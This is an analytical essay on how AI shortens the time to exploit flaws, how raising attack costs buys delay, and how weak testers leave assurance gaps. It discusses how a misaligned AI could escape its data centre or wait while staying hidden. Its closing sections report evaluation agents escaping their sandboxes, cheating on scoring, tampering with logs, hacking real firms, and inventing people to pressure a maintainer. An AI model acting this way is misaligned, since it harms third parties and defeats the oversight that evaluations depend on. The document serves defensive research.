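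Attackers and defenders don't always start at the same time. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw, so both sides start when the patch is released. With a zero-day, the attacker may finish before the defender has started. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals who were using a flaw in Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed. Google's analysts began tracking the campaign only in late September, after the criminals had emailed executives claiming to have stolen their data.

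### What an average of minus seven days means

Google's security firm Mandiant tracks the time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. The mean was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the mean for 2025 at seven days before the patch.

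This average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers are known to have used. A few long-running secret attacks can also pull it down. Suppose attackers first used nine flaws 10 days after their patches and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean would be −7 days, even though nine of the ten patches came first.

Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch is available. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that this happened with 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied from 2023. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that many of the dates are estimates. Undetected attacks would make the true average time of first exploitation even earlier.

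AI doesn't explain most of this fall. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, note that professional attackers were beating patches before AI agents existed. AI's effect is clearer in how quickly an attacker can exploit a flaw once its patch is public.

### The attacker's clock

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models 18 recent Firefox patches and timed how long they took to build exploits from them. Claude Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour, and eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla puts repairs in Firefox's public source code before it ships them, and users would not get the patched browser for another 18 days. The test used only the component that runs websites' code, so a real attacker would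 have had more work to do. Mythos also built eight exploits from 21 Windows patches without access to the source code, and each gave an ordinary user's account full control of the computer.

Some attackers may not need to wait for a patch to learn about a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of it, well before the patch was public. If a rumour is enough to find a flaw, keeping the details secret until the patch is ready gives less protection.

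The fastest documented strike began on 31 August 2026, when an attacker directed a few hundred AI agents at PaperCut, a program that manages printers in schools and offices. The security company GreyNoise found that the agents took just under four hours to go from an empty workspace to the first real victim. Once the full campaign started, they broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. SC Media reports a total of at least 440 servers, with 395 named victims. The attacker gained control of the whole network at only 12 of them.

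Attackers can also save time by preparing in advance. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and pass their access to a second group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A security team that used to have a working day to respond to a minor alarm may now have almost no time.

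### The defender's clock

Defenders usually take days or weeks to respond. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Verizon's annual breach report found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully repair flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to CyberScoop. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* gives the previous year's figure as 32 days. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days from a different dataset.

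*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes over a billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Companies closed the median case nine days after detecting it, but 35% of cases were still open four weeks after the US government had warned that attackers were using the flaw. About 9% had no prospect of closing soon. An attacker who needs only one way in can look for the flaws that remain open.

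The records also show that companies repaired more than ever in 2025 and still fell behind, because the number of cases had grown nearly eightfold in four years. Verizon suggests that the data may show a limit, a "speed of light", on how fast any process that depends on human checks and approvals can go. Qualys sells tools that automate repairs, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

| Attacker | Measured time | Defender | Measured time |
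|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1 hour (the flaw in Java) | Notice | 14 days (median intrusion) |
| Build | Under 1 hour (first Firefox exploit) | Release a repair | 19 days (median for the Firefox patches) |
| Strike | 26 seconds (11 PaperCut victims) | Install it everywhere | 43 or 87 days (medians) |

The table compares some of the fastest attacks on record with typical figures for defenders, so it exaggerates the usual gap. But a superintelligence would presumably be at least as fast as the best attackers so far. The table also leaves out break-ins that don't rely on a software flaw. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) attributes 31% of breaches to exploited flaws, so most begin in some other way, such as with a stolen password.

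A faster attacker makes a defender less safe even if the defender works as quickly as before. Suppose a company takes 43 days to install a patch. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, they have 13 days to use it. If they need only an hour, they have almost the whole 43 days.

In June, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), responded to this pressure by telling federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. The worst flaws now have a three-day deadline. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell into this group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Three days would have been fast enough to stop the PaperCut campaign, which began four days after the flaws became public, but too slow for the PHP flaws in October. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying those out on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix.

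Defenders can reasonably delay fixing most flaws if they can predict which ones attackers will use, but those predictions assume human attackers. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos triggered 13 of those 14 and used one of the "unlikely" ones to take full control.

### What extra searchers can speed up

A superintelligence could also run many copies of itself. How much this helps depends on how much of the work the copies can share. Suppose that finding and exploiting a flaw takes 10,000 hours of expert work. The copies can divide 9,000 of those hours, for instance by reading different parts of a program. The other 1,000 hours go to steps that each depend on the one before, such as learning what a first flaw gives access to and then looking for a second flaw from there.

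Suppose a task would take one person 10,000 hours, and 9,000 of those hours could be divided among several workers. Ten people would need 1,000 + 9,000 ÷ 10 = 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work. If 10,000 AI copies each thought 50 times faster than a person, they would need (1,000 + 9,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ 50, or about 20 hours.

| Searchers | Sequential steps | Shared work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
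| 1 person | 1,000 hours | 9,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| 10 people | 1,000 hours | 900 hours | 1,900 hours |
| 10,000 people | 1,000 hours | 0.9 hours | About 1,001 hours |
| 10 AI copies, 50 times faster | 20 hours | 18 hours | 38 hours |
| 10,000 AI copies, 50 times faster | 20 hours | About 1 minute | About 20 hours |

Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. The search can't take less time than its sequential steps, however many copies work on it. Ten fast copies would finish in 38 hours, and adding another 9,990 would save only 18 hours. The attacker would gain more by splitting the 10,000 copies into teams of ten and running 1,000 searches of this size at once, each on a different target.

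For the same reason, a shortage of computers might barely slow a single search. With hardware for only 100 copies, the search would take about 22 hours. If the shortage instead reduced each copy's speed from 50 times human speed to five times, the search would take 200 hours. A shortage would also limit how many searches the attacker could run at once.

Physical experiments are a firmer limit on the attacker's speed. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 sequential hours are spent waiting for a test on real equipment, such as memory chips or a pump. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait, so the 10,000 copies would need about 118 hours instead of 20. Even at the 2,400-fold speed in the AI 2027 scenario, the thinking would take less than half an hour, but the test would still take 100 hours. Biological attacks probably involve more waiting than attacks on software.

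An attacker may also have to slow down to avoid detection. It can study a downloaded program in private, but it can't test an attack on someone else's server without leaving traces, as the attempts on Amazon's decoys did. Spies who stay hidden for months tend to use only the tools already on a network and to imitate its administrators. Hiding is easier on routers and similar devices, which often can't run monitoring software. Because of this, Charrier and colleagues think their count of zero-day attacks on such devices is too low.

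### Attacking everyone at once

Many organisations save money by sharing emergency resources, assuming they won't all need them at once. Suppose 50 hospitals share five repair teams, and a team takes three days to restore one hospital's computers. A team is always free if attackers hit one hospital a week, but if they hit all 50 on the same morning, the last hospital gets its computers back after 30 days. Similarly, six spare controllers may be enough for 50 water companies whose equipment rarely fails at the same time, but not if attackers disable all of it at once.

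Emergency plans can also depend on one another. Two hospitals may each plan to send their patients to the other. This works if only one of them is in trouble.

Attackers already try to deprive victims of the means to recover. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes criminals who delete backups and lock defenders out of their emergency accounts before demanding a ransom. The usual response plan then fails because it depends on those backups and accounts. Mandiant recommends a separate recovery system that would survive the loss of everything else.

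A simultaneous attack also prevents defenders from learning from the first victim. Passengers on Flight 93 fought back because they had heard what happened to the other hijacked planes. Computer security relies on the same kind of warning. Suppose an attack works on all 100 banks in a country, and defenders need a day to analyse the first break-in and protect the rest. An attacker who hits one bank an hour gets into 24 before the others are safe, but one who hits them all in the first minute gets into all 100. The analysis is then useful only against a second wave.

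Buterin's argument therefore depends on his condition that a hostile AI can't hack every city's defences at once. This condition is easier to meet if the cities use different systems, since an attacker would then need many flaws ready on the same day. Striking everywhere at once is also risky, because the attacker can't correct its mistakes between victims. It might rehearse on copies of common software, but it would know less about how each network is set up. That may be one reason the PaperCut campaign took over so few whole networks.

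### Where defenders can match the speed

Defenders can run many copies of an AI too. OpenAI's agents patched the Linux flaws they found. Software patches can also reach users automatically. Mozilla now releases smaller Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Microsoft's automatic update service for companies typically gets a patch to 90% of enrolled devices in seven days, much faster than Verizon's figure of 43 days.

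Amdahl's law applies to defenders as well. Suppose 3 of those 43 days go into understanding the flaw and writing the fix, and 40 into testing, approving and installing it. An AI that understood the flaw and wrote the fix instantly would save only 3 days. To save more, the company would have to let updates install themselves without approval. A faulty update would then spread as quickly as a good one, and an attacker who took control of the update system could reach every computer at once.

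Defenders also need time to check reported flaws. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, warns that AI can report flaws much faster than engineers can assess them. A computer can confirm a flaw that crashes a program, but someone who knows the business may have to decide whether a user was supposed to see a certain file. The Center for Internet Security says that a backlog of reports has already forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including curl's.

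Faster software updates don't help much when the flaw is in hardware. Defenders can sometimes work around a fault in a chip, as they largely did with Meltdown. If they can't, they need new chips, which someone has to design, manufacture and install.

Hospitals have trouble installing even ordinary patches. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices and industrial controllers often have fixed maintenance periods, software that only the manufacturer can change, or a requirement to keep running. In 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. Ezra and Zhang, writing for the investment firm a16z, expect AI to cause more outbreaks like WannaCry but no general collapse, partly because professional criminals want to keep access they can make money from. A misaligned AI might not have that reason to hold back.

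Water systems can take even longer to patch. Suppose a water company has 200 pumping stations, and a technician has to visit each one to update its controller. Two technicians who each manage two stations a day need 50 working days, even if an AI wrote the patch in a minute. Some equipment will never get a patch. Ezra and Zhang mention attacks this autumn on supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer receive updates. The water company's quickest defence may be to disconnect its controllers from the internet and run the pumps by hand, if it still has enough staff who know how.

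## Estimating how much time a higher attack cost buys

Defenders who can't repair every flaw in time can still raise the attack cost, which is the least money, computation or labour an attacker needs to break a defence by any route. A higher attack cost is often enough to stop human attackers, but it may only delay a superintelligence.

### Why a high price stops people

A determined thief with the right tools can break most bicycle locks. A good lock still helps, because the thief can usually find a bike nearby that's easier to steal. Criminals who break into computers make similar choices. Suppose a gang thinks a break-in at a small company has a one in ten chance of earning a $20,000 ransom. An attempt is worth $2,000 on average, so if it costs $3,000, the gang will do better elsewhere. The gang also may not have $3,000 to risk, and its members don't want to go to prison.

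Some defences rely on attacks taking a lot of effort, though nobody planned them that way. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, hackers used to spend a long time learning how the machinery in water systems and power plants worked before they could attack it. AI has sharply reduced that effort, and someone has already attacked US water systems with a script that AI apparently wrote.

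Raising the cost of an attack might not deter a misaligned AI the way it deters a thief. A bike lock works because the thief will settle for any bike, but an AI that wants to escape the data centre it runs in can't choose an easier data centre. If it cares about escaping far more than about money, it will spend everything it has if necessary. It might hold back for fear that a failed attempt would expose it, but that depends on the attack's risk rather than its cost.

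### A formula for the time bought

Suppose an attacker's capability per dollar doubles every *D* months. An attack that costs $8,000 today will cost $4,000 after *D* months, $2,000 after 2*D* and $1,000 after 3*D*. An attacker with $1,000 to spend therefore has to wait 3*D* months.

If defenders first make the attack 1,000 times as expensive, it costs $8 million, and the price has to halve about ten more times before the same attacker can afford it. In general, raising the attack cost *k* times buys this much time:

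time bought = *D* × log₂(*k*) months

log₂(*k*) is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to *k*. A thousandfold increase equals about ten doublings, which take about 60 months if *D* is 6 but about ten months if *D* is 1.

Each further doubling of the attack cost adds only *D* months, so defenders who want to stay permanently out of reach have to double it every *D* months. Slowing AI progress has a larger effect. If *D* rose from 6 to 12, a thousandfold increase in the attack cost would add 120 months. If *D* stayed at 6, defenders would have to make the attack a million times as expensive to gain the same time.

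### How fast AI hacking is improving

Researchers estimate something close to *D* by measuring the length of the hacking tasks an AI can complete by itself, expressed as the time a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and estimates the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

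In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports similar figures from Lyptus Research, which tested ten human experts for comparison. Results from the research non-profit METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. The table uses each figure as *D*.

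| Estimate | *D* | Time bought by a 10-fold increase | Time bought by a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 33 months | 98 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 27 months | 80 months |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 19 months | 57 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 16 months | 47 months |
| METR, software tasks | 4.2 months | 14 months | 42 months |

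AISI's February estimate doesn't depend much on any single model. Leaving one out moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so a thousandfold increase in attack cost would give defenders 41 to 50 months. Progress since February is a larger source of uncertainty. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a faster trend. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models completed nearly all of them, so the test can hardly measure more capable models.

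Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests and puts Mythos about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. If Mythos was a single jump and progress then returned to its old pace, the 47 months become 40. If the pace has increased, fewer than 40 remain. Epoch AI also warns against judging the pace by the number of flaws reported, because spending on finding them rose sharply when Mythos appeared.

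These tests don't measure cost directly. An AI that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily do the old ones at half the price. Token prices also change, so *D* could be much smaller than the table suggests. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) notes that the price of output from OpenAI's reasoning models fell from $60 to $8 per million tokens in five months of 2025, equivalent to halving every 1.7 months. One price cut doesn't establish a trend, but if prices kept falling that fast while capability per token doubled every 4.7 months, *D* would be about 1.3 months and a thousandfold increase in attack cost would buy only about a year.

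An attacker's budget can also grow. AISI found that Mythos got further through a simulated attack the more tokens it could use, up to the limit of 100 million, so spending more does bring more success. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that the AI computing capacity added each quarter was doubling every 9 months. If an attacker's budget grew at that rate and *D* was 4.7, the attacker's total capability would double every 3.1 months, and a thousandfold increase in attack cost would buy 31 months instead of 47.

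### What one break-in costs

AISI published a more direct measurement of attack cost on 1 December. Its Zero Energy test is a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median cost of breaking in was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest reported cost was about $50. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from hacking.

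The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.6 from one model to the next. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, so the previous step was from an attack that didn't work to one that cost $429. A smooth curve doesn't show such a step, and a defender watching only the price would have had no warning of it.

The Zero Energy figures also show why the formula can overstate how long a network stays safe. RAND's hobbyist has $1,000 and can already afford the $168 attack. If defenders made it 1,000 times as expensive, it would cost $168,000, or 168 times the hobbyist's budget. At AISI's February rate, the network would then be safe for about 35 months. The formula gives 47 months because it also counts the 12 months since the hobbyist could first have afforded the attack.

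### The cheapest route sets the price

An attacker can choose the cheapest way in, so making one route more expensive may achieve nothing. Suppose an attacker can get into a company by tricking its help desk for $2,000, exploiting its software for $5,000 or breaking into its building for $50,000. The table shows what happens if the company makes some of these routes 1,000 times as expensive, assuming that *D* is 4.7 months for all three.

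| What the company hardens | Cheapest remaining route | Attack cost | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Help desk | $2,000 | None |
| Help desk | Software | $5,000 | 6 months |
| Help desk and software | Building | $50,000 | 22 months |

Suppose a fourth route, unknown to the company, costs $3,000. Hardening both the help desk and the software would then gain the company less than 3 months, but it would believe it had gained 22. A known route gives only an upper limit on the cost of an attack. An estimate based on known routes is therefore the most time the defender could have gained, and the true figure may be zero.

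One example of this problem is Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the AI to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes nobody had meant to leave open. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

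The cost of each attack route may also fall at a different speed. Better AI makes software flaws cheaper to find, but it lowers the cost of sending a burglar much less. A company that closes its software routes, so that attackers have to break into the building, may gain more than the 22 months in the table, at least until capable robots are cheap.

### One idea can cancel years of hardening

The formula assumes that attacks get easier gradually. When Mythos found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK, the expected work of breaking the scheme's smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. That is a sudden drop by a factor of 2²⁶, or 26 doublings, which would take about ten years at AISI's February rate. If HAWK's designers had made the scheme 1,000 times harder to break beforehand, and the new attack had still reduced the work by the same factor, the scheme would have ended up about 2¹⁶ times easier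 to break than the original was before the attack.

The longer a defence has to last, the more likely it is that someone will find a way to break it in that time. Among the quantum-resistant designs that survived the first round of NIST's competition, researchers broke about 6% a year. At that rate, the chance of a break within 47 months is a little over 20%. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, the chance would be about 91%. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 6% comes from young designs.

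A sudden gain in resources, like a new idea, can cancel an increase in attack cost. An AI that took over a data centre with 1,000 times its previous computing power would cancel a thousandfold increase on the same day.

### Reasons to buy delay anyway

A misaligned AI may appear well before any AI is superintelligent. If the attack it needs takes more resources than it has, people have a chance to discover the problem and retrain or replace the system. Current models have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the most difficult ones, which Irregular calls "elite".

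Attacks that require more work often take longer, which gives defenders more chances to notice them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an NCSC assessment that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days before an intrusion is discovered. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, that median would imply roughly a 5% chance per day and a 94% chance over eight weeks. The real chances are lower, since Mandiant can't count intrusions that nobody noticed. The extra work also only helps defenders if it happens where they can see it. They would have nothing to detect if an AI spent those eight weeks breaking a cipher on its own computers.

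Delay also gives people time to work on alignment and governments time to respond. Even a short delay could matter a great deal if they used it as urgently as Buterin hopes.

Companies can also gain time by restricting access to their strongest models. In tests that American and British government institutes reported in July, Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, reached the most serious stage of an exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in an average of 20. AISI, the British institute, estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability.

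### Reasons to expect little from it

The time available can be much shorter than experts expect. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that by early May, GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. Epoch AI later explained that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos and that the version Anthropic gave its partners was clearly better. Epoch AI's figures still put the two models only about four months apart.

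The time gained by restricting access is shrinking too. AISI previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between closed and open-weight models. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that the open-weight GLM 5.3 had used patches that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. Restricting access also does not protect against a misaligned AI already running inside the company that made it.

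Delay can help the attacker as well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a patient attacker can study the target, wait for good conditions and learn from failed attempts. An AI that expects to become more capable has even more reason to wait, if it can stay hidden and its developer doesn't replace it. If it improves faster than the defences do, the delay will strengthen its position.

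Progress might also speed up abruptly as AI takes over more AI research. If *D* fell to one week, a thousandfold increase in attack cost would delay attackers by ten weeks. Few institutions could use that time well unless they had already prepared.

Finally, people may feel safer and do less. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter saying that organisations have only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. The letter calls for making such attacks more expensive, but Axios notes that it contains no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand has also warned of "months, not years", according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*.

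Most hardening is still worth doing to stop criminals. But these arguments imply that the delay it causes should count as protection against a superintelligence only if some other project will use the time.

### What to do with the time

Defenders can also use the formula to work out how much they must raise the cost of an attack to gain the time they need. Suppose a water company needs 18 months to replace controllers that it can't patch. Attacks on the old ones must cost 2 to the power 18/*D* times the most its likely attackers can spend today. That is about 5 times if *D* is 8 months, 14 times if *D* is 4.7, and over 260,000 times if *D* is 1. Disconnecting the controllers from the internet would probably achieve a factor of 14, but the company could not count on it to achieve 260,000.

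The project should leave a defence that depends less on the attacker's budget. Installing new controllers that will need the same protection in three years repeats the problem. Replacing a weakened cipher, removing a connection or proving a small component correct can help for longer. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Fast patching is useful but has to continue indefinitely, whereas a service taken off the internet stays off without further work.

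Even good repairs may only delay a misaligned superintelligence for longer. People would have to use that time to build AI systems that don't want to attack, or to reach a political decision not to build the dangerous ones. Alignment researchers would need a method whose success they can check before the time runs out. Governments would need to agree beforehand which test result or incident would make them act, because negotiating after the warning could use up the whole delay.

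Everyone involved also has to keep measuring *D*. In November 2025, AISI's estimate implied that a thousandfold increase in attack cost would give 80 months of protection, so a project that needed 60 months would have looked safe. Three months later, the estimate implied 47 months, which would have been too short for the same project.

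## Interpreting tests run by attackers weaker than the real one

AISI could estimate the cost of breaking into Zero Energy because its models got in. When every attempt fails, a test is harder to interpret, because either a strong defence or weak testers could explain the result. The assurance gap is the difference between what tests by available attackers show and what the real attacker could do. Nobody can measure this gap for a superintelligence, but retests of published defences show how large it can be even with human attackers.

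### What 300 failed attempts establish

Suppose a company hires testers who try 300 times to break into its network and fail every time. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the breach rate is therefore about 1% per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts is a quick way to get this figure.

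That is a weak guarantee even against an attacker who uses the same methods as the testers. At a breach rate of 1%, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once. To show that the chance of a break-in is below 5% against an attacker who tries a million times, the company would need about 60 million failed test attempts.

The calculation also treats the attempts as independent. If the testers ran one AI model 300 times and it kept returning to the same five ideas, the company has tested only five ideas. Five independent failures give an upper bound of about 45%.

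More importantly, the bound applies only to attempts like those the testers made. Suppose one in ten of the real attacker's attempts would use a method the testers didn't know. The familiar methods have a breach rate of at most 1%, but the unfamiliar one could succeed every time, so the bound for the whole mixture is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. Millions more tests with familiar methods would lower it only to 10%. If the attacker knows that its unfamiliar method works, it will use nothing else, and the company will have learned nothing from the 300 failures about the attacker's chance of success.

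### What happened when stronger attackers repeated the tests

Researchers in image recognition learned early that a test that finds no failures can be misleading. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the change makes a program mistake, for example, a cat for a bus. Attackers usually make one by calculating which tiny change to each pixel would push the program furthest towards a mistake, making those changes and repeating. This is like finding a valley in thick fog by feeling which way the ground slopes.

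In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by obscuring the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to alter a picture so that the program misclassifies it. Altered pictures could still fool the program, but the usual attacks failed to find them, so the defences did well in their designers' tests. Athalye and colleagues found other ways to estimate the gradient, and defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. With each of those six in place, the program classified no more than 9% of the altered pictures correctly.

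The retest stayed within the limits that each paper had set on what an attacker could know and how much a picture could change, so the designers couldn't object that it was unfair. The designers had also known everything about their own defences, but they lacked an attack made to fit the defence, and perhaps the motivation to find one.

One of the other two defences trained the program on altered pictures, and its designers' claims held up in the retest, although the program still got more than half of the altered pictures wrong. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical proofs, whose validity doesn't depend on how hard anyone has tried to break the defences.

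Seven years later, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences against the manipulation of language models. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero. Defences for AI models have an unusually poor record, so these results don't indicate how often a bank vault or a cipher would fail a retest. They do show that the assurance gap can run from almost 0% to over 90% without a superhuman attacker.

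### Screening DNA orders before and after a repair

Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for the instructions for a dangerous protein. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether the screening software would still recognise such proteins after an AI had redesigned them. They created more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The systems failed to detect thousands of the variants.

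The researchers then worked with the screening providers to repair the software. In a second trial, the repaired software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. The proteins it missed exist only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how they would behave in reality, and some may be harmless.

This test was useful because the researchers tried an attack that the software's designers had not prepared for, and the providers had a repair in place by the time the study came out. But the 97% applies to redesigned versions of proteins already known to be dangerous, made with the design tools of the time. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers it a significant future challenge to predict dangerous proteins that nobody has made yet. The second trial gives no detection rate for those.

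### When the test enclosure was the weak defence

Developers test how well an AI can hack by letting it attack fictional targets inside a sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep it away from real ones. In 2026, several testers discovered that they had been wrong about their sandboxes.

| Tester | What the tester had assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents worked separately and could reach outside only through controlled services | Agents exchanged notes, and one of the services had unknown flaws |
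| Anthropic, Google, Meta | Tests built by an outside company had no internet access | A misconfiguration had left it open |
| AISI | Agents would use the internet to download tools | Some agents also used it against real people |

OpenAI had the most warning. According to its technical report, agents began leaving one another notes in May in the internal service that supplied their software packages, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to get online. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed it. OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about and resumed testing two days later.

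The next day, agents began getting out again through a different, previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to their test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by METR and the research group Redwood Research. The investigation covered about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate sandboxes from 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then worked for days on getting the scoring program to accept the cheat and even tried to tamper with logs.

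OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three break-ins at real organisations. The models had internet access, although they had been told they did not, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew they had it. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four runs, models attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.

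The review itself missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Irregular's tests led to incidents involving two more developers' models. In May, Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems, again partly because a fictional company shared a real one's name (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The models reportedly took no information, and Google says "the model acted appropriately". Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular when Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a flaw at another company, according to Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

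AISI, by contrast, had switched on internet access deliberately. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Misconfiguration contributed here too, since some instructions wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed.

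Most of these incidents are poor evidence that AI can defeat a well-built enclosure. Anthropic's models used basic techniques and went through an open path, and the company believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. OpenAI's case comes closer to supporting the objection to d/acc, because its agents found previously unknown flaws in a program the enclosure relied on. Even so, OpenAI concludes that such groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

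The cause was often human error, but that is not very reassuring. If a developer argues that a test is safe because the enclosure is sealed, the enclosure has to actually be sealed. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable when the stakes are this high and asked for federal standards for testing and containment. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, was surprised that the developers had not anticipated these events or watched their models in real time, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*.

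### Giving testers inside knowledge

The cheapest way to make testers stronger is to tell them things that a real attacker would have to find out. Testers who start with the source code, the network plan and an ordinary employee's password can spend all three weeks of a test attacking, instead of spending the first two exploring. This head start partly makes up for having less time or skill than the real attacker.

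Comparing testers who know different amounts about a defence is one way to check the test. Someone who knows more should do at least as well as someone who knows less. If the less informed testers get further, the better informed ones are probably using a bad attack. Athalye and colleagues list this result among the signs that a defence has only confused its testers.

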